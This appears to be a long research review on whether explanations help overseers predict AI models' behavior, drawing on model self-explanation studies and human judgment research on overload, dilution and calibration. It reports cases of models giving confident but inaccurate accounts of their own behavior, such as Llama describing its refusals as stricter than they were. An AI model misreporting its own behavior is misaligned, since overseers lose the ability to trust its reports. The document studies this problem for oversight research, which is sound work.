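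A simpler experiment from the same paper shows that a model can behave consistently without being able to report how it behaves. The researchers taught a model to imitate 100 imaginary biased coins by showing it sequences of heads and tails. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state the probability of heads. On the other half, the model's flips had about the right proportions, but its stated probabilities were less accurate than giving the average probability for every coin. Explanation training on 40 of these coins made the stated probabilities much more accurate. The training worked about as well on the 10 coins it left out, so the model had not just memorized corrections for particular coins.

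Pres and colleagues had to work to prevent empty answers, because in early attempts models often reported that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be accurate, but an overseer can't learn from it which requests the model treats as unsafe. The training also can't teach a model to report behaviors that don't appear in the training examples, so the explanations may leave out rare ones. The researchers did not test the explanations on requests designed to make them fail.

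### Training on unusual behaviors

Karvonen and colleagues used the investigations from their CHIVE pipeline to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own unexpected behaviors. A good explanation of Gemma's error about randomNum, for instance, would be that the parameter names caused it and that renaming them should prevent it.

The researchers then tested the explanations on behaviors that the models had not seen in training, with other AI models predicting the effects of edits. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations confidently described the effects of specific edits, but they were often wrong. A strong predictor can often work out the right answer from the transcript, so a confident error is more likely to harm its predictions than those of a weak predictor, which has little accuracy to lose.

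Explanation training worked somewhat better with planted hints. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing that a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved as an outside reader of the transcript. The smaller model did not improve.

The results were more consistent when the researchers trained the models to predict instead of explain. After a conversation, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would have changed its behavior. Both models improved substantially, including on planted hints and on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, neither of which appeared in training. On new investigations, their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, so a trained model could judge an edit someone else proposed about as well as a strong outside model. Writing an explanation is harder because the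 model has to find the right cause itself.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Privileged access would be a strong reason to ask the model for an explanation instead of another model that has read the transcript.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They then asked the predictors to forecast the target model's next answer, as before. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

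| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's explanation cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In a second record, where she had more education and had been at the company longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right with that model's own explanation and wrong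 with the other model's.

But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in June. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. So most of the useful information in these explanations seems to be about the task and how language models usually approach it.

The remaining advantage is real but does not require a model to observe its own workings. A model that has learned that short tenure makes people quit will tend to both mention tenure and base its decisions on it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could also come from facts models learn about their own behavior during training. The test compares the target model's explanations only with explanations swapped in from models that had not been trained on its behavior.

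Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, which would let it predict its own behavior better than another model could. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behavior, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the behavior just as well.

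These two results are compatible because a model's own account can help predict its behavior better than someone else's account and still contain nothing an outsider couldn't learn from a record of that behavior. The second test covered only two small models and yes-or-no predictions about edits, so larger models might still have some privileged access.

### Why the studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary explanations helped with nearly every combination of target model and predictor, while the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues had specially trained misled strong predictors. Some of this difference comes from the baseline, which is how well the predictors did without explanations. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the most capable models available. The two stronger ones gained less even as a share of the possible improvement, at about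 23% compared with 33% to 36% for the weaker three. But a strong baseline only limits how much an explanation can help and cannot by itself make predictions worse, so the trained explanations must also have contained errors that the strong predictors believed.

The format of the input may matter too. A record with a dozen features contains few possible reasons for a model's answer, and a reader can easily apply the stated reason to a new record. Chatbot conversations contain far more details that could have caused a behavior. Mayne and colleagues also ran their test on written questions about social stereotypes, one of which asks whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. The NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. However, these questions differ from the main datasets in subject as well as format. Explanations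 also helped little on the self-driving car dilemmas, even though those follow a fixed template.

The difference between ordinary and odd behaviors fits more of the evidence. A model asked to explain its answer tends to give reasons that would make the answer sensible. For a routine prediction about income or diabetes, these are often close to its real reasons, which would explain why another model's explanation works almost as well as its own. CHIVE selects behaviors because they are unexpected, so the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. The same problem can arise when a model can offer an acceptable reason but something less acceptable influenced its choice, as in the dilemma where GPT-5.2 twice spared the women. Without training, Llama gave rules about its refusals that had a similar fault, since they described it as stricter than it was when answering requests.

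None of these studies varied the type of behavior while holding the format and the predictors constant, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the hiring model's account of its decisions would help an overseer predict the effect of more management experience. The account would be much less reliable for predicting the effect of a line about Spanish or a change of first name, which the overseer has more reason to worry about and is less likely to guess correctly.

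## Too much information to use

A true and relevant explanation can still fail if it contains more than its reader can use. Suppose the hiring model came with an accurate list of 40 factors and their weights. An overseer who applied the whole list to every résumé could predict the model's decisions very well. A real overseer would probably look at only a few factors, and not the same few each time. In the lens model, this is a loss of consistency, which lowers accuracy even if the overseer understands every factor.

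Karelaia and Hogarth found no such loss when they compared tasks with different numbers of facts. A more direct test is to give the same judges more and more facts about the same cases.

### Horse races and basketball games

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described such a test with eight expert handicappers, who assess horses' chances of winning. Each handicapper chose the 5 variables they would most want from a list of 88 in the charts of horses' past performances, and then their best 10, 20 and 40. They predicted the first five finishers in a series of races using their 5 variables, and then updated the predictions as they received their sets of 10, 20 and 40.

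*Additional information*, a chapter of teaching notes, reports that in races with ten horses, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time with either 5 or 40 facts. They expected to be right 19% of the time with 5 facts, 24% with 10 and over 30% with 40. Slovic points out that although average accuracy stayed flat, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more facts, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same.

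The handicappers also judged races a second time. The more facts they had, the more their two rankings of the same race differed. This was true whether Slovic counted changes in the predicted winner, changes in any of the five positions, or the total number of places that horses moved in the ranking.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because the handicappers gained something from the extra facts but lost about as much by using them inconsistently. The later facts might instead have been useless, since the handicappers had left them out of their first five, but then the growing inconsistency should have made the predictions worse. Eight people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

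A single extra fact can also make predictions worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score. Half of the participants also learned the teams' names, and their predictions were less accurate. Knowing the names led them to rely less on the statistics, partly because they liked to bet on familiar teams against the odds. Basketball fans believed that the names helped, and were more confident when they knew them. When they bet real money, they earned less with the names than without them.

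A team's name can be useful information. A fan who sees it may know that the star player is injured, and an ideal reasoner could use this to improve on the statistics. But the participants gave less weight to better evidence when they knew the names.

People can make this mistake without receiving any new facts. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, people who first predicted details of a baseball game, such as how many hits each team would get, were then worse at predicting the winner. The researchers ruled out fatigue and inattention. Thinking about the details made people give less weight to the information that best predicted who would win. An overseer who works through an explanation point by point before predicting what an AI will do may make the same mistake.

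However, more information often helps. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who collected more information before making an estimate were more accurate. But people who choose to collect more information may also be better at using it, whereas readers of an explanation usually don't choose how much it contains.

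### A price model with its workings on display

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of overload with a machine learning model. The team ran four experiments with 3,800 people, and the version published in 2021 has the same main conclusions.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. One version used only bathrooms and square footage, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the amounts, while others saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

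The amounts on display were a complete and correct explanation. Anyone willing to do the arithmetic could have worked out the model's price exactly.

Participants guessed each price the model would predict before seeing it. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the largest, doing worse than people who saw no workings. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and the second, where 750 people saw prices closer to the US average. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they tested the eight-feature group against the other three groups combined, including the one with the easiest display.

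Participants then saw the model's price and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The model was more accurate than they were, so on ordinary apartments they would have done best to copy it. People who saw how the two-feature model worked did not give estimates any closer to the model's price than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. A third experiment measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's price, and this didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

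Participants also had a chance to notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the workings included the $350,000 figure that caused the error.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they encountered the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings again corrected it less, but with the message there was no significant difference.

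Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which works using just a few numbers. The problem there seems to be less the amount of information than that it distracted participants from the apartment.

The experiments also suggest that predicting a system and catching its mistakes can conflict. People who didn't see the model's workings tended to assume, wrongly, that it would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted that it would give a lower price than it did. But having a lower number in mind may have helped them give a more sensible estimate of their own.

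### How people reason with rules, weights and bars

Two studies from the National University of Singapore examine how readers use an explanation. In each, the researchers listened to students think aloud as they predicted an AI system's answers. They turned the students' strategies into computer models of a reader with limited memory, then fitted the models to the answers of a larger online group to infer which strategy each person used.

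Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a neural network would sort wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they are edible, based on six attributes. Some people saw rules in the form of a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11%, where each answer determines the next question. Others saw weights, and had to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results. A third group sometimes saw rules and sometimes saw weights. Each explanation matched the network's answer on 90% of the test cases, so a reader who applied it perfectly would have scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

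People scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine with the rules in view, but 63.9% on both when they had to remember them. Following a decision tree is quick and fairly reliable, but one misremembered threshold can lead to the wrong branch. People who learned weights instead of rules did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. From memory, they scored higher than the rules group on wine (72.3% against 63.9%), but with the explanation in view they scored lower on mushrooms (65.6% against 78.7%). Weights fit the mushroom task less well because the network's decisions there were less like a simple sum.

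People used weights in two ways. Some did rough arithmetic, which one student called "too complicated for me". Others ignored the exact numbers and learned which attributes pointed to which answer, and roughly how strongly. According to the computer model, the second strategy was right 73% of the time on wine, against 48% for arithmetic. On mushrooms, where the sums were easier, arithmetic did better, by 63% to 53%.

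People also had to change one attribute to flip the network's answer. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, but on mushrooms the type of explanation made no significant difference. The computer model estimates that people with rules used the least accurate strategy, repeating an earlier change, in about 43% of trials.

These scores probably overstate how well the explanations work, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who had failed questions about how to read the display. Every group in the study saw explanations, so the results don't show how much either kind improved scores.

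*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) did include such a group. Its 335 participants used five attributes to predict an AI system's answers about people's incomes, types of forest or the quality of wine. One group saw signed bars, which showed how strongly each attribute pushed the system toward one answer or the other. Another saw unsigned bars, which showed how strongly attributes supported the system's answer but not which answer that was. Attributes that counted against the answer had no bar.

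| Subject | No explanation | Unsigned bars in view | Signed bars in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |

Adding up the signed bars usually reveals the answer, because they explain the same prediction that the participant has to guess. When the bars were absent, people who had trained with them scored 79.7%, 56.6% and 66.7%. None of these scores was significantly better than the score without explanations, although that group had only about 50 people across all three subjects.

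Nearly everyone who saw signed bars and was not guessing at random seems to have added them up. Among people who saw unsigned bars, 37% to 39% worked out each attribute's direction from earlier cases and then added the bars, which was the most accurate approach. Another 22% to 35% ignored the bars, and most of the rest looked for earlier cases that were similar on the attributes with the longest bars. These figures depend on the fitted models, and by a measure that penalizes complexity, an ordinary neural network matched the people who saw signed bars better than those models did.

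### Shorter and more selective explanations

Shortening an explanation does not always fix its presentation, because it may remove something readers need. The unsigned bars contain less information than the signed bars, but they omit the direction of each effect, which readers had to reconstruct from memory.

The evidence on length is mixed. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also tested three weights instead of six, and trees with two levels instead of three, but neither change made a significant difference. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when explanations contained at most 8 concepts. A survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations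 made readers slower and less satisfied. It also describes a study of 70 people in which the amount of information did not significantly affect performance.

The two-feature price model doesn't show whether cutting information from an explanation helps, either. Its display was short because the model was simple, so nothing was missing. A designer who shows only two of the eight features in a more complex model gives the reader an incomplete account.

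An explanation can also be too short for a reader who uses information inefficiently. For example, an AI reader that Guo and colleagues tested did better with five features than with the three that mattered. They also reanalyzed the experiment on book and beer reviews, including a selective display that switched between explaining one possible answer and explaining both. It barely changed people's accuracy, like the other displays in that experiment.

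Selection usually keeps the factors that mattered most in the case being explained, but different factors may matter in the next case. Suppose the hiring model adds up points and invites anyone with a total above zero. One applicant has a total of −5, and the explanation mentions only the largest factor, a deduction of 6 points for lack of management experience. It omits the 1.5 points that the model would add for fluent Spanish, which would still have left this applicant below zero. But those points would get an applicant with a total of −1 an interview.

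A short explanation can also leave out the condition that makes it true. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) compares two messages to a successful loan applicant. The short one states that the applicant could have borrowed $65,000, and the longer one adds that this is because of their fair credit score. A reader of the short message might wrongly expect the same result for someone with bad credit. People preferred the longer message, though the study did not test whether it improved their predictions.

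Readers' preferences may be a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), people thought they would need to see many more paintings before making up their minds than others actually needed. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), an expert said that seeing 30 plots at once was overwhelming, but some users felt more confident after a short explanation even though they didn't fully understand the system.

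The message about unusual apartments is the clearest success for selective presentation. It worked because the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but this would help only with the kinds of unusual cases it can detect.

### Letting the reader ask

An interactive explanation lets readers choose what to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

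More recent studies provide only indirect evidence. *SimXAI* (2026) improves the conversational part of TalkToModel, a tool that answers questions about a model's predictions. In 30 sessions, people correctly answered more questions about the explanations with the new version, and 80% preferred it. Because the study compared two chat tools, it doesn't show that chatting is better than reading.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) let some participants explore a system's predictions through an interactive interface, but 21.3% of them never did. Using the interface had no significant overall effect on how predictable people felt the system was, though the effect varied with the type of explanation. The study measured participants' impressions rather than how accurately they predicted the system's behavior.

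Some interactive tools also let the overseer ask "what if" questions, such as what the model would predict if a patient's glucose level were 50. This avoids overload, but it helps only with the questions the overseer thinks to ask.

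## How irrelevant details weaken good evidence

Even a short explanation can make predictions worse if it contains irrelevant details. Suppose the overseer of the hiring model knows from hundreds of past decisions that the model rejects nearly everyone who lacks management experience. The explanation for one such rejection also mentions that the applicant likes sailing, which the overseer knows has no effect on the model. If this detail still makes the overseer less confident that the model will reject the next applicant without management experience, the overseer is showing the dilution effect.

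### Beads from two boxes

Shanteau published one of the earliest demonstrations in 1975, which Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each bead back before drawing the next. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

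In one sequence, the first two beads were white. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct probability at this point is

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 84.5%

The next two pairs each contained one white and one red bead. A white bead multiplies the odds of the mostly white box by 7/3 and a red bead multiplies them by 3/7, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged, but the participants' estimates still fell.

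| Beads so far (W = white, R = red) | Share of white beads | Correct probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 100% | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| WWWR | 75% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | 67% | 84.5% | 60.6% |

Participants' estimates were too cautious after the first pair, and each uninformative pair moved them further from the right answer. Participants may have averaged the evidence when they should have added it up. The correct probability depends on how many more white beads than red ones have appeared, and that difference is two in every row. The share of white beads falls from row to row, as the estimates did.

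Averaging also goes wrong when the new evidence is weak but useful. In an example that Hotaling and colleagues adapt from earlier research, a witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank. A second witness saw only that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. The second testimony should strengthen the case, because it rules out many other people, but it usually makes people judge Smith less likely to be guilty. If the first testimony is worth 8 points and the second is worth 2, adding them gives 10 and averaging them gives 5.

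However, averaging doesn't explain everything. For *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (2013), Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues blended the faces of two men in varying proportions and asked 19 students which man's family each blend belonged to. The students were often less accurate when they saw a whole face than when they saw only its more informative half, especially if the other half was weak evidence for the same family. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, and if they had only been averaging, adding a second half that was equally weak should have made no difference.

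### Predictions about people

The name "dilution effect" comes from experiments that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published in 1981. They asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied each week. People predicted low grades for a student who studied 3 hours and high grades for one who studied 31. When they also learned facts that other people had rated as completely irrelevant to grades, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved toward the average, sometimes by a large amount.

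Nisbett and colleagues' explanation is that people predict an outcome by judging how closely a person resembles the typical case of it. Features that don't belong to the typical case reduce the resemblance. Someone who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles people's image of a failing student. If that person also plays tennis and keeps plants, the resemblance is weaker, even though neither hobby affects grades.

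### When people must justify their predictions

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, suspected that dilution would be worse when people had to defend their predictions, because they would try to take more information into account. Earlier research had found that such accountability reduced several other errors. It made people less attached to their first impressions, for example, and more realistic about how likely they were to be right.

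They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student named Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Students who felt they had no useful information were told to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university. Some students learned only Robert's study hours. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that his friends considered him honest. Two other groups received additional useful evidence that pointed either to the same conclusion as the study hours or to the opposite one. Half of each group expected a recorded interview about how they had formed their impressions, while the other half knew their answers were confidential.

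The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, in either direction.

| Evidence | Confidential | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and evidence for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and evidence for the opposite conclusion | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by 45% when answers were confidential and by 82% when participants were accountable. For accountable participants, these facts had almost as much effect as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Results were similar in a second task, in which participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

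When accountable participants had more evidence for the same conclusion, they made more extreme predictions than participants whose answers were confidential, so they were not simply being cautious. Their written thoughts suggest that they were trying to use every detail. One learned that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, and inferred that he was emotionally unstable and would do badly in his studies. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

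Many overseers of AI systems must justify their decisions to a manager, a regulator or a court. If Tetlock and Boettger's result applies to them, accountability will help them make better use of good explanations but also lead them to draw more unwarranted conclusions from poor ones. The evidence is weak because each combination of conditions had only 10 participants. Robert was also fictional, so his grades had no correct value. If participants overestimated the effect of study hours, irrelevant facts could even have made their predictions more accurate.

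### An interview that made predictions worse

An experiment with real outcomes can show whether extra information makes people less accurate. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for a particular semester. Before the prediction, the researchers showed the interviewers the student's earlier grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers also predicted a second student's grades without an interview, using only earlier grades and basic facts such as major and courses.

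Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. The earlier grades alone had a correlation of 0.65, so the interviewers would have done much better by repeating the earlier grades they were given. Grove's meta-analysis could only compare studies that used interviews with studies that didn't, but here the same people made predictions both ways.

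The researchers also tested whether the interviewees' answers mattered. One group of interviewers could ask anything. A second group could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and received truthful replies. A third group asked the same type of question, but halfway through, the interviewee secretly began answering by a rule unrelated to the truth. The answer was yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. By this rule, the answer to "Do you enjoy studying?" is no, because E is in the first half and S is in the second.

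No interviewee had trouble keeping up the random answers. Interviewers who received them rated the information at least as valuable as the other interviewers did, at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for truthful two-option answers and 3.12 for open conversation. Their predictions were also no less accurate. The correlation was 0.42 with random answers, 0.20 with truthful two-option answers and 0.29 with open conversation, and the differences were not statistically significant.

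Dana and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to dilution. The simplest kind of dilution, in which an interview moves every prediction toward the average by the same proportion, would not change the correlation with actual grades, so the interviews must have affected some predictions more than others, or in different directions. An interviewer who finds one student impressive and another evasive will raise the first prediction and lower the second. If these impressions are worthless, they add random error, which lowers the judge's consistency in the lens model.

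A second study did not find the same loss. In it, 64 students watched a recording of an interview that someone else had conducted, in which the answers were either truthful or entirely random. The table compares the correlations with actual grades in the two studies.

| Basis of prediction | Study 1: conducted the interview | Study 2: watched the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
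| Judgment without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Judgment with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Interviews reduced accuracy less in the second study, mainly because people did much worse without one. Accuracy with an interview was about the same in both studies. Earlier grades were a weaker guide to the results of the students in the second study, so there was less useful evidence for an interview to dilute. Watching an interview may do less harm than conducting one, but the studies involved only five and eight interviewees, so a few unusual semesters could have made the difference. When Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, interviews still lowered accuracy significantly.

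The viewers also often failed to recognize random answers. After learning that half of the recordings contained them, they still judged 19 of the 32 random interviews they had watched to be truthful. In a third study, 169 students read a description of the methods and ranked them by how much each would help with accurate predictions. More than half ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

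Dana and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.31 looks respectable for an interview. Only a comparison with predictions made without an interview showed that interviewing had reduced accuracy.

### Competing accounts of dilution

If similarity causes dilution, an irrelevant detail should sometimes strengthen a prediction. Peters and Rothbart confirmed this in two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (2000). Predictions based on a person's category became weaker when a detail made the person seem less typical of that category, and stronger when it made the person seem more typical. If people were averaging the evidence, an irrelevant detail would never make them more confident. Peters and Rothbart argue that the original experiments found dilution because the details they used happened to be atypical.

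An explanation of an AI system could therefore also make an overseer too confident. If the hiring model rejects an applicant for lack of management experience, and the explanation adds that the applicant has held only junior positions, the case seems more typical. The overseer may then be more confident in the next prediction, even if the model doesn't use job titles.

Another explanation is that people normally mention things for a reason, so when a researcher tells participants that Robert is cheerful, they may reasonably assume that it matters. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) tested this with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant information diluted people's judgments, but not if the researchers had warned them that some of the information might be irrelevant.

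In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that telling participants to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before making a judgment. Kemmelmeier takes this as evidence that irrelevant details change how people perceive the case, regardless of why they think someone mentioned them.

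The disagreement affects how explanations should be designed. An AI system's explanation also appears to offer relevant reasons, so a reader has some grounds for assuming that each detail matters. A warning that parts of the explanation may be irrelevant could solve the problem if the conversational account is right, but if Kemmelmeier is right, someone has to delete those parts. Another option is to change the order in which people use the evidence. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* explores having people judge first from the strongest cue, such as a diamond's weight when estimating its price, and then adjust for the other cues. An overseer could similarly write down a prediction based on past behavior before reading the explanation.

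Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to reduce the influence of conversation by having witnesses provide the details. Their 200 participants read about a man on trial in Paris for a fatal assault. One group read a reliable witness's report that the defendant had threatened the victim, and their average estimate of the probability that he was responsible rose from 59% to 66%. Another group also read an unreliable witness's statement that the defendant took long strides and liked bright clothes, and their average barely changed, from 63% to 61%.

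This suggests that dilution doesn't require an experimenter to vouch for the details. However, participants could have assumed that whoever summarized the trial had included the clothes for a reason. The unreliable witness may also have made the whole case against the defendant look weaker. In a second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a juror would be. Dilution appeared when the irrelevant statement came from the unreliable witness but not when it came from the reliable one. When it came from the reliable one, though, the unreliable witness had reported the threats, and that testimony had lowered belief in the defendant's guilt, so there was little good evidence left to dilute.

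*A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) presents the most radical challenge to the idea that irrelevant details weaken good evidence. In five experiments with objectively correct answers, people were less confident when they received an irrelevant piece of evidence along with a useful one, as in earlier research. But they judged the two pieces together fairly accurately, and overestimated the strength of the useful piece when they saw it alone. Sanborn and colleagues think that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. Someone who hears only that a student studies 31 hours a week might imagine that the student is also bright and enjoys the courses, until other facts replace these guesses.

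If so, irrelevant details can make judgments more accurate. This account doesn't fit the bead experiment, where the first estimates were too low and became worse, but it may fit others. Most dilution experiments measured only whether predictions became less extreme. That change reduces accuracy if the original predictions were about right or too cautious, but improves it if they were too extreme. An overseer who trusts the available evidence too much could therefore benefit from some dilution.

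### A large study that found no dilution

In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on student grades with 796 people. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose the most favorable analysis afterward, and they varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one set of details. Participants received evidence of either high or low grades, with or without irrelevant facts such as that the student called himself cheerful. The irrelevant facts did not make predictions less extreme.

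Highhouse and colleagues conclude that the dilution effect is less robust than earlier researchers claimed. Their result also weakens the case that accountability makes dilution worse, because Tetlock and Boettger used the same kind of task with about a fifth as many people. It matters less for the interview experiment, where people formed impressions of someone they had met and the researchers measured accuracy.

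Other large studies have found dilution. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies, with 2,535 participants in total, in which people judged someone's moral character. Irrelevant information made judgments of both good and bad people less extreme, though more reliably for bad people. Dilution therefore seems to occur in some tasks but not others. The typicality account could explain this, since the irrelevant details may fit people's image of the category better in some studies than in others. But nobody can yet reliably predict which irrelevant details will weaken a judgment, so a designer would have to test the ones in a particular explanation.

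### Distracting details and language models

Besides making people less sure of the right answer, as in dilution, an irrelevant detail can lead them to a specific wrong one. In a randomized experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* added conspicuous but misleading findings to descriptions of patients. Students' average diagnostic accuracy was 27% without the misleading finding, 11% when it came at the beginning of the description, and 17% when it came at the end. Errors related to the misleading finding rose from 13% to over 30%.

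This distinction helps in interpreting research on language models, which often act as predictors or judges in tests of explanations. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on tests with MedDistractQA, a set of medical questions with added distractions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues found in *The Medium is the Message* that nonclinical information in patients' messages influenced the treatments that language models recommended.

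These results show that irrelevant material can change a model's answer, but not that it does so by weakening good evidence. Some kinds of text may also mislead models more than irrelevant details do. In the Radiological Society of North America's report *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, the researcher Dietrich suggests that confident or authoritative wording easily misleads models because their training rewards following it. Dietrich thinks models may find it easier to discount conspicuous but irrelevant details.

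The shift toward "no effect" in the CHIVE test may resemble dilution, if the predictors assumed that most edits make no difference and the tools' output weakened their reasons for thinking otherwise. But some of the output pointed the predictor to a different cause, which is closer to what happened to the medical students. For example, descriptions that mentioned famous streamers led the predictor away from the correct explanation.

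Researchers could separate the two possibilities by giving the predictor descriptions of the model's activity during a different conversation. If its estimates still shifted toward "no effect", the shift could not come from evidence in the descriptions about the case at hand. The other conversation would have to be on a similar subject. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear when details are so remote that nobody could connect them to the judgment, such as a spate of methane storms on Jupiter.

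## Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

Although dilution makes people less sure of their predictions, extra information can also make them surer without making the predictions more accurate. Slovic's handicappers expected to pick more winners as they received more facts, but their accuracy stayed the same. An overseer's confidence matters because it affects which predictions they check and whether they follow a rule or override it.

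### How to measure calibration

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated overseer gives many predictions a probability of 80%, about 80% of them come true. Most people are not well calibrated. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that people taking general-knowledge tests were typically right about 75% of the time when they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they were certain.

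The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Researchers also use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an overseer makes 100 predictions about the hiring model. They are 90% sure of 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. They are 60% sure of the other 40, and 24 of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 69%, so overconfidence is also 9 points. The two measures differ when someone is too sure of some predictions and not sure enough of others, because these errors cancel in the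 overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

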